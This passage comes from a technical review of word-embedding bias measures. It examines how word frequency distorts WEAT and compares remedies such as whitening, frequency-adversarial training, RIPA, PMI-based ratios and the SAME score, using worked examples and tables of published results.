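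Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this remedy on WEAT. They wanted to improve Hard Debias, which removes a gender direction from word vectors. Because they suspected that frequency distorts that direction, they deleted one principal component from the vectors before applying Hard Debias. The table gives the size of d for three gender tests with male and female names as the attributes.

| Vectors | Career / family | Mathematics / arts | Science / arts |
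|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, unchanged | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GloVe, Hard Debias | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GloVe, component removed, then Hard Debias | 1.53 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| word2vec, unchanged | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| word2vec, Hard Debias | 1.80 | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| word2vec, component removed, then Hard Debias | 1.73 | 1.51 | 0.68 |

Deleting the component changed the listed values by at most 0.02 for GloVe and by 0.06 to 0.15 for word2vec. (Some GloVe values probably lack a minus sign. The 0.09 has a p-value of 0.57, but a one-sided permutation test with equal lists gives p-values above 0.5 only for negative effects. The change for mathematics and arts may therefore be from 0.07 to −0.09.)

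These results don't show how much of the original d came from frequency, because the table has no row for vectors with only the component removed. Wang and colleagues also chose the component by testing each one in turn, not by its relation to frequency. They kept the deletion that made it hardest for a clustering program to separate 500 male-leaning words from 500 female-leaning ones after debiasing. That was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec. The word2vec result in particular could reflect something other than frequency.

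### Training vectors that hide frequency

*FRAGE*, by Gong and colleagues, tries to remove frequency information from the vectors during training. A second program, the discriminator, predicts from a word's vector whether the word is popular or rare. The main program adjusts the vectors to improve at its ordinary task and to make the discriminator's predictions wrong. The two programs train in alternation, and if the method succeeds, the vectors no longer reveal whether a word is popular or rare.

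The resulting vectors are specific to the task used in training. Sasaki (2022), in *Analyzing the Effect of Cross-lingual Transfer, Compression and Whitening*, adapted the idea to vectors that already exist. This version looks for new vectors that minimise

squared distance from the original vectors − λ × the discriminator's error

The first term keeps the vectors close to the originals, and λ, which Sasaki set to 0.02, determines how much fooling the discriminator counts.

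Sasaki defined popular words as the most frequent 10 per cent of the vocabulary. For the GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words, that is about 220,000 words, probably including nearly every word in the WEAT lists. The discriminator isn't trained to distinguish one popular word from another, so it doesn't directly reduce frequency-related differences between the vectors for "he" and "caterpillar", or for a common name and a moderately rare one. Even if the discriminator can't separate popular words from the rest, the vectors could still distort WEAT. Van Loon and colleagues recommend frequency-agnostic vectors as an alternative to statistical control, but they didn't run their own analysis on such vectors.

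### ZCA whitening

Ono and colleagues propose the most thoroughly tested adjustment for WEAT. Zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) whitening is a transformation that makes a set of vectors vary equally in all directions. It targets anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a few directions, and replaces each vector x with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ), where Σ^(−1/2) = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The columns of U are the principal components, and Λ contains the variance along each one. The formula subtracts the average from each vector, then divides the result's coordinate along each component by that component's standard deviation. Unlike component removal, it keeps every component, so nobody has to choose how many to discard.

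Suppose two words have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) after subtracting the average, and the variance across the vocabulary is 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Their cosine is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviations, 2 and 1, gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The two words looked similar only because both had a large value in the first direction, where large values are common.

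Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it moves the vectors less than any other whitening transformation. The choice doesn't affect WEAT, because the others differ from ZCA only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves every cosine the same.

They tested seven models: GloVe, word2vec, the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and one version each of BERT and RoBERTa with further training that spreads out their vectors. They estimated μ and Σ from up to 100,000 vocabulary items for GloVe and word2vec, and from up to 100,000 sentences of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the others. They added 0.001 to each variance so that very small variances wouldn't produce enormous values, but didn't test how much the results depend on the amount added. They then recalculated d and p for the ten standard tests.

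Whitening greatly reduced the crowding. Before whitening, the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.997 in GPT-2, where almost all vectors pointed the same way, and 0.821 in BERT. Afterwards, the average was at most 0.040 in any model.

The table shows d before and after whitening for three of the seven models, with an asterisk for p below 0.05.

| Test | GloVe | word2vec | GPT-2 |
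|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 1.17* → 1.18* | 1.54* → 1.32* | 0.25 → 1.13* |
| Instruments / weapons | 1.30* → 1.16* | 1.63* → 1.03* | −0.87 → 1.05* |
| European American / African American names | 0.95* → 0.24 | 0.67* → 0.22 | 1.24* → 0.57* |
| The same groups, names from the hiring study | 1.32* → 0.81* | 1.31* → 0.78* | 0.94* → −0.33 |
| The same names as in the row above, shorter attribute lists | 1.32* → 0.81* | 1.31* → 0.78* | 0.91* → −0.27 |
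| Career / family | 1.72* → 1.63* | 1.89* → 1.81* | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| Mathematics / arts | 1.28* → 1.27* | 0.97* → 0.09 | −0.58 → 0.69 |
| Science / arts | 1.09* → 0.94* | 1.14* → 0.59 | −0.54 → 0.81 |
| Mental / physical disease | 1.30* → 1.08* | 1.38* → 1.14* | −0.01 → 1.55* |
| Young / old people's names | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.72 → 0.33 | 1.25* → 1.15* |

Of the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 lost significance, 10 gained it and 48 kept their status. Seven of those 48 stayed significant, but their effect sizes changed by more than 0.5.

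Eight of the 12 losses occurred in the race tests. GloVe's effect size on the first race test fell from 0.95 to 0.24, about the size that random labels typically produce with 32 names per list. The eight losses aren't independent evidence, because BERT accounts for three of them and GPT-2 for two, and two of the race tests use the same names. In one of the versions with further training, all three race effects grew instead, for example from 0.86 to 1.07 for the names from the hiring study.

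For the two static models, Ono and colleagues may have used the same attribute words in both race tests with the hiring study's names. The tests should differ in their attribute words, yet each model gives identical effect sizes for the two tests, before and after whitening. In 2017, the same word2vec vectors gave 1.24 with the longer attribute lists and 0.72 with the shorter ones.

The case for whitening is strong for language models. Few people doubt that English texts describe musical instruments more pleasantly than weapons, but the unadjusted GPT-2 vectors gave the opposite result, with a d of −0.87. Whitening changed d to 1.05. It also raised GPT-2's agreement with human ratings on WordSim-353, a standard set of word pairs, from 0.26 to 0.62.

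All 10 gains in significance came from language models. In the static models, 19 of the 20 effect sizes fell, possibly because crowding had inflated them. Another possible reason is that whitening gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones. If the weak directions contain mostly noise, the scores within each list spread out and d falls, even when the original result was sound.

The similarity ratings help to choose between these explanations. Whitening raised GloVe's correlation on WordSim-353 from 0.48 to 0.59, so the whitened vectors seem to represent meaning better, which is some reason to trust their lower effect sizes. For word2vec, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on WordSim-353 and rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on another set. These small, opposite changes are weak evidence that the mathematics and arts effect is really 0.09 and not 0.97. Ono and colleagues sensibly advise auditors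 to report results from both the original and the whitened vectors.

### Does whitening remove the frequency effect?

Ono and colleagues measured how crowded the vectors were, how well cosines matched human ratings and how the WEAT results changed, but they didn't measure word frequency. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the race effects shrank because the names differed in frequency. They say it isn't fully clear why the losses were concentrated in the race tests.

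Sasaki's dissertation offers indirect evidence on whether whitening and the discriminator method correct different faults. If they do, using both should help more than using one. Sasaki applied each method alone and both together to GloVe and BERT, and measured how well the resulting vectors predicted human ratings of sentence similarity.

For GloVe, whitening raised the score by 3.6 points and the discriminator method raised it by 7.7. Adding whitening to the discriminator method gave no significant further gain for GloVe, but it gave another 5.8 points for BERT. Sasaki concludes that whitening and frequency removal largely overlap in static vectors, while in BERT whitening also corrects something else. A follow-up in Japanese, *白色化が単語埋め込みに及ぼす効果の検証* (Sasaki, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2023), found the same contrast with more models, though the discriminator method didn't improve word2vec.

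This argument assumes that the discriminator method removes all of the frequency effect and nothing else, which Sasaki says needs further checking. Two methods can also improve the same sentence scores by changing the vectors in different ways.

Sasaki also plotted the top two principal components of GloVe, which followed frequency before whitening but not after. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because all directions have practically the same variance after whitening. The choice of the top two is therefore close to arbitrary, and frequency could still vary along any of the others.

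Whitening can't erase information about frequency, because anyone with μ and Σ can reverse the transformation and recover the original vectors. It only changes how much weight that information gets. Suppose a direction that follows frequency accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in vectors with 100 entries. If the two target lists lie one standard deviation apart along it, and the two attribute lists do too, the distortion is about 0.10 before whitening and 0.01 afterwards. The standard deviation of the cosines also shrinks, in GloVe from 0.21 to 0.11, so the effect on d would fall by a factor of about five rather than ten.

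If the direction originally had less than an equal share of the variance, whitening would increase its weight and enlarge the distortion. This is unlikely for GloVe's leading components, but frequency might also affect weaker ones.

Ordinary whitening also implicitly assumes that all words are equally frequent. It counts each vocabulary item once, although "the" makes up almost 6 per cent of English text and "isotropy" appears only about 3.5 times in every 100 million words. Rare words form most of the vocabulary, so they largely determine μ and Σ. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each word by its frequency. The table gives the paper's scores for predicting human ratings of sentence similarity.

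| Adjustment | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Removing the top components | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary whitening | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Frequency-weighted whitening | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Ono and colleagues used the ordinary version for GloVe and word2vec, so the weighted version might change their results. But Yokoi and colleagues use frequency to weight each word and don't try to remove it from the vectors. They also test sentence similarity rather than bias.

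A direct test would be to train vectors on shuffled text, whiten them and check whether frequent words still score as more male than rare ones. None of these whitening studies includes that test.

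## Measures that replace the cosine: inner products and co-occurrence ratios

Whitening and frequency matching keep WEAT's cosine, but in the proof of Proposition 1 the problem arises because the cosine divides by the attribute words' unequal norms. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore drop that division and use an inner product in their measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA). Other researchers compute bias from co-occurrence counts, without word vectors.

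### What cancels in RIPA

RIPA starts from a pair of attribute words, a and b, such as "man" and "woman". The difference between their vectors, scaled to length 1, is the relation vector r, and a target word's score is its inner product with r:

RIPA(w) = w · r, where r = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

If a = (4, 3) and b = (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4) and r is (0.6, 0.8). A target word at (2, 1) then scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the positive sign means it is more strongly associated with a than with b. With several pairs, r is the first principal component of their differences.

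Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, λ(w · a) equals PMI(w, a) − log k, and the same holds for b. Subtracting one from the other removes log k. It also removes the target word's own frequency, because PMI(w, a) is the log of p(w | a) / p(w), and p(w) appears in both terms. That leaves

w · (a − b) = (1/λ) log [ p(w | a) / p(w | b) ]

Each probability is a share of one attribute word's neighbours, so the score doesn't depend on how many neighbours that word has. A neutral target word scores zero even if attribute word a is ten times as common as b.

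Dividing by ‖a − b‖ brings some frequency back. According to the same researchers' 2018 theory of word analogies, the squared length of the difference is

‖a − b‖² = ( α − log [ p(a | b) × p(b | a) ] ) / λ

where α is a negative constant that depends on the model. The scale of the scores therefore depends on how often a and b occur near each other. Suppose λ is 1, α is −1, and each word makes up 1 per cent of the other's neighbours. The length is then √(9.21 − 1) = 2.87. Randomly deleting nine tenths of the occurrences of a leaves p(b | a) at 1 per cent but cuts p(a | b) to about 0.1 per cent, so the length rises to 3.24 and every score shrinks by about 12 per cent.

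This side effect is mild. A score of zero stays zero, the target words keep their order, and the factor would cancel if someone calculated WEAT's d from the scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues even count the scaling as an advantage, since without it scores would grow merely because a and b are unrelated and far apart.

With GloVe, the attribute words' frequencies cancel only if the bias term learned for each word equals the log of that word's count. If they differ, the scores of all target words, including neutral ones, shift by the same amount.

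### Where frequency can return

The derivation assumes perfect reconstruction, which trained vectors are far from achieving. Because r has length 1, RIPA equals ‖w‖ × cos(w, r) and lies between −‖w‖ and ‖w‖. In Schakel and Wilson's physics abstracts, "June" had a vector length of 5.95 and "October" 3.83. If both had a cosine of 0.1 with some relation vector, their scores would be 0.60 and 0.38. That gap would reflect a real difference in co-occurrence if reconstruction were perfect, but in a trained embedding it may only reflect the greater frequency of "June".

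In a related objection, Schröder and colleagues (2021) doubt that a vector's length is very informative about fairness in applications, many of which use the cosine anyway. For a whole list of words, they prefer to divide by the length of each word's vector so that every word counts equally.

The inner product also includes the contribution of any direction along which words' positions vary with their frequency. If f is a word's position along such a direction, RIPA contains the term f(w) × (f(a) − f(b)), divided by ‖a − b‖. A perfect embedding of shuffled text would give every word a RIPA score of zero, but the SGNS vectors that Valentini and colleagues trained on shuffled Wikipedia had strong frequency directions. Common words would therefore probably look male under RIPA too, though the shuffling experiments didn't test it.

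Comparisons on ordinary text support this suspicion. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions on the Google News vectors with ten gender pairs. RIPA and the cosine difference usually agreed on whether a profession leaned male or female, with an average kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* found a correlation of 0.923 between the two scores. Measures that agree this closely are unlikely to differ completely in their sensitivity to frequency.

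Zhang and colleagues also tested the claim that RIPA hardly depends on the choice of pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues had written that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would make a negligible difference. In the Google News vectors, this replacement changed the direction of bias for 91 of the 320 professions. The theory requires the pairs to have roughly the same difference vector, so this result doesn't strictly refute it. But ordinary pairs don't meet this requirement, since the difference vectors of the ten gender pairs had an average cosine of only 0.5 with one another. Across all ten pairs, RIPA was about as unstable as the cosine, with kappas of 0.42 and 0.45.

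RIPA's need for word pairs also limits where it can replace WEAT. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* reports RIPA scores for direct gender bias but not for indirect bias, partly because the attribute words for indirect bias have no natural partners. Pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "caress", also lack obvious partners. Yet Ethayarajh and colleagues considered these lists the most likely to differ in frequency.

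### Does SGNS add bias to the text?

RIPA can be used to compare an embedding with its training text. For each word, Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated the score in SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia and the score that the Wikipedia counts would give under perfect reconstruction. They averaged the scores over ten gender pairs. The table gives the mean absolute scores.

| Words | Number | In the corpus | In the vectors | Ratio |
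|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, presumed neutral | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.95 |
| Stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | 1.78 |
| Words gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | 2.26 |

The change for neutral words was not significant (p = 0.84), but the other two changes were (p < 0.001). Negative scores on this scale are female. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the corpus to −1.047 in the vectors, and "housekeeper" from −0.132 to −0.927. Some words moved in the male direction instead. "Doctor" went from −0.135 to −0.059, and "architect" went from female to male (−0.063 to 0.162).

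Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared neighbours, which draw "nurse" closer to female words than direct co-occurrence alone would.

The corpus scores depend on two estimated constants, λ = 1 and α = −1. A different positive λ would multiply all the corpus scores by the same factor, so the conclusion that neutral words keep their strength depends on the estimate. The contrast between neutral and stereotyped words does not. (A negative λ, which Mimno and Thompson's measurements of SGNS suggest, would break the formula, because it would make the squared length of a − b negative.)

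The choice of words may explain part of the contrast. The stereotyped words came from a list of analogies that an earlier study had produced with an embedding, so embeddings tend to place them far to one side. The neutral words were a random sample of words that each occurred at least 10,000 times. The experiment therefore provides no information about rare words, and it doesn't show whether the remaining bias in the vectors comes from frequency.

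### Why RIPA has no p-value

Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately attach no significance test to RIPA. An association between "door" and "man" is less likely to be an accident if the words occur together 1,000 times rather than twice, but the vectors don't record how often they do. The researchers call WEAT's significance test "disingenuous" because it doesn't account for these counts.

That criticism is too harsh if a researcher reads the p-value only as a statement about how the target words are grouped, but it is fair to many published interpretations. The remedy is to use the counts, as Vallebueno and colleagues later did for GloVe, and this is much simpler with a measure that uses only counts.

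### A ratio of shares

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, studied such a measure. It is the difference between a target word's PMI with the attribute list A and its PMI with the list B. As in RIPA, the target word's own frequency cancels:

PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [ p(w | A) / p(w | B) ]

Here p(w | A) is the share of w among all neighbours of the words in A. The calculation uses no vectors, so the result doesn't depend on any assumption about reconstruction.

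Suppose the words in A have 10,000 neighbours in a text and the words in B, which are ten times as common, have 100,000. "Doctor" occurs 20 times near A and 200 times near B. It makes up 0.2 per cent of the neighbours in both cases, so the score is log 1 = 0. If nine tenths of the occurrences of the B words were deleted at random, "doctor" would make up about 20 of the remaining 10,000 neighbours, and the expected score would still be about 0. In the Wikipedia experiments, similar deletions shifted the cosine scores of whole groups of words.

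The score is also easy to interpret. In the 2014 Wikipedia, with the usual lists of female and male terms, "nurse" scored 1.317. Since e^1.317 is 3.73, its share of the words near female terms was 3.73 times its share of the words near male terms.

Pooling the lists, however, lets common words dominate, whereas WEAT gives every attribute word equal weight. In the 2021 Wikipedia, "he", "his" and "him" account for 94 per cent of all occurrences of the eight male terms, and "she", "her" and "hers" for 86 per cent of the female ones. The score therefore mostly measures how often words co-occur with pronouns, and the nouns hardly affect it.

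### Confidence intervals

When w is a small part of each list's neighbours, the ratio of shares is almost equal to an odds ratio, for which statisticians have a standard formula. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

score ± 1.96 × √( 1/n_A + 1/n_B )

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of times w occurs near A and near B. For "doctor", with counts of 20 and 200, the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.46, which means a share near A between 0.63 and 1.58 times the share near B. With counts of 2 and 20, the score is still zero but the interval runs from −1.45 to 1.45, or from 0.23 to 4.3 times. Rarity makes the result less certain without moving it in either direction.

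*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares the odds-ratio test with a permutation test that reshuffles the attribute words of an SGNS score. Among 50 first names that both sexes use, the permutation test found a significant gender bias in Wikipedia for only one, even at the 10 per cent level. The odds-ratio test found a significant bias for most of them. The permutation test uses variation among 16 attribute words, while the odds-ratio test uses variation in the counts, so the odds-ratio test isn't simply a more powerful version of the permutation test. Unlike the permutation test, it can work with one word per list, but it doesn't show whether other attribute words would give the same result.

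The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the formula treats every co-occurrence as independent. A single article about a female nurse may contribute dozens of them.

### Agreement with outside data

Valentini and colleagues checked whether the measure gives sensible results by comparing it with cosine scores on two corpora, Wikipedia and a collection of film and television subtitles. They used three outside standards: the percentage of women in 44 occupations, the percentage of women among people with each of the 50 names, and people's ratings of about 4,650 words as masculine or feminine. The table gives the correlations.

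| Corpus | Standard | PMI measure | GloVe | SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | Names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Word ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Subtitles | Occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles | Names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Subtitles | Word ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

No method is best in every test. Counting co-occurrences works about as well as training an embedding, except for occupations in the subtitles, where SGNS is clearly better. These results suggest that frequency did not badly distort the words' relative cosine scores, since the PMI measure should otherwise have done much better. But a correlation depends only on how the words compare with one another, so it would not reveal a shift of all the occupations towards the male side.

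### Common and rare words

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* applied the PMI measure to the same Wikipedia vocabulary used for the cosine scores. In the original text, no frequency group leaned strongly male or female on average. In the shuffled text, the average PMI score was roughly constant across frequencies, whereas the cosine scores of common words leaned heavily male.

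With the PMI measure, every group leaned slightly male, even in the shuffled text. The study suggests that bias measures pick up the gap in frequency between male and female terms. For rare words, small counts may be one reason. Female terms occur about a third as often as male ones, so the counts near them are smaller, and the log of a small, noisy count is too low on average. For example, if a count that should be 2 comes out as 1 or 3 equally often, its average log is 0.55, while log 2 is 0.69. This effect should fade for common words, but they lean slightly male too, so it can't be the whole explanation.

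Scores also became much more scattered as words became rarer. If a researcher ranked the whole vocabulary by this measure, many rare words would land at both extremes by chance. So although the averages show no trend, the score of an individual rare word can be unreliable, and its confidence interval matters as much as the score.

### Zero counts and indirect associations

If a word never occurs near any word in A, its score is log 0, or minus infinity. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count, but the size of that number can determine the score. Suppose A and B have the same total number of neighbours, and a word occurs 0 times near A and 3 times near B. Adding 0.5, as the 2023 paper does, gives log(0.5 / 3.5) = −1.95. Adding 0.01, as the study of frequency does, gives log(0.01 / 3.01) = −5.71. Scores from the two studies therefore aren't comparable for words with a zero count.

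Embeddings handle sparse data better because they can use a word's similarity to other words. In Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues measured a bias for "nurture", but the result for its rarer synonym "nourish" was not significant. That could mean there was either no bias or too little data. They recommend adding synonyms and other forms of a word to the target list.

The PMI measure also counts only direct co-occurrence, a limitation that synonyms don't fix. It misses associations that arise from shared neighbours, which an embedding might capture. The two methods can even disagree in direction. In the subtitles, "evil" occurred more often near male terms, but its embedding score indicated a female association. Valentini and colleagues note that it is hard to trace what produces an embedding score, since indirect associations and unequal frequencies can both affect it.

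*Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) estimates direct co-occurrence from the inner products of word vectors with context vectors, which gives a finite value even for pairs that never occur together. This method requires the context vectors, which users typically don't keep separately.

The PMI measure requires the text itself or a table of its co-occurrence counts. Valentini and colleagues took about 20 minutes to count co-occurrences on a desktop computer, less time than training an embedding. PMI can't be used for ready-made vectors trained on private or very large collections. It also doesn't measure what a model has learned, since two embeddings trained on the same text would have the same PMI scores.

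### The SAME score

Schröder and colleagues designed another measure, Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings (SAME), to correct different faults of WEAT. It first divides each word's association score s by the largest value possible with the attribute lists. The result is the cosine between the target word's vector and the difference between the two lists' mean vectors, where each attribute vector is scaled to unit length before averaging. It therefore runs from −1 to 1 in any embedding. SAME then averages the absolute values over a single list of target words, which prevents words that lean male from canceling words that lean female, as can happen in WEAT.

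SAME does not correct for frequency. With fixed attribute lists, its score for each word is WEAT's s multiplied by a constant, so it contains the same distortion. Taking absolute values can increase that distortion. If unequal attribute frequencies add 0.05 to every target word's score, WEAT's d doesn't change, but SAME can rise. Random noise also raises SAME, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

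SAME has advantages for its intended purpose. Schröder and colleagues trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences in which they controlled how often each of 258 occupations appeared with male and female pronouns. When they retrained a model on sentences generated with the same probabilities, the spread of the word scores varied by 12 per cent for SAME and 15 per cent for WEAT. They also propose reporting both the average score, which shows whether the whole list leans one way, and the standard deviation, which shows how much the words differ. Of these two measures, a large frequency error shared by the whole list would affect only the average.

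### Which measure fits which question

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare RIPA, the PMI measure and SAME directly. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, defines both WEAT and a PMI measure for a study of 18th-century newspapers. Words in scanned newspapers are hard to count because text-recognition errors split a word's occurrences among several misspellings and make zero counts more likely.

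The PMI measure suits testing whether a word appears disproportionately often near mentions of one group in a text, provided the text is available and the counts aren't tiny. RIPA is more useful for comparing a text with the vectors trained on it. SAME measures how far a list of words leans in either direction within an embedding. Only WEAT's d is designed to compare two target lists with each other, so replacing it with one of the others changes what is being measured.
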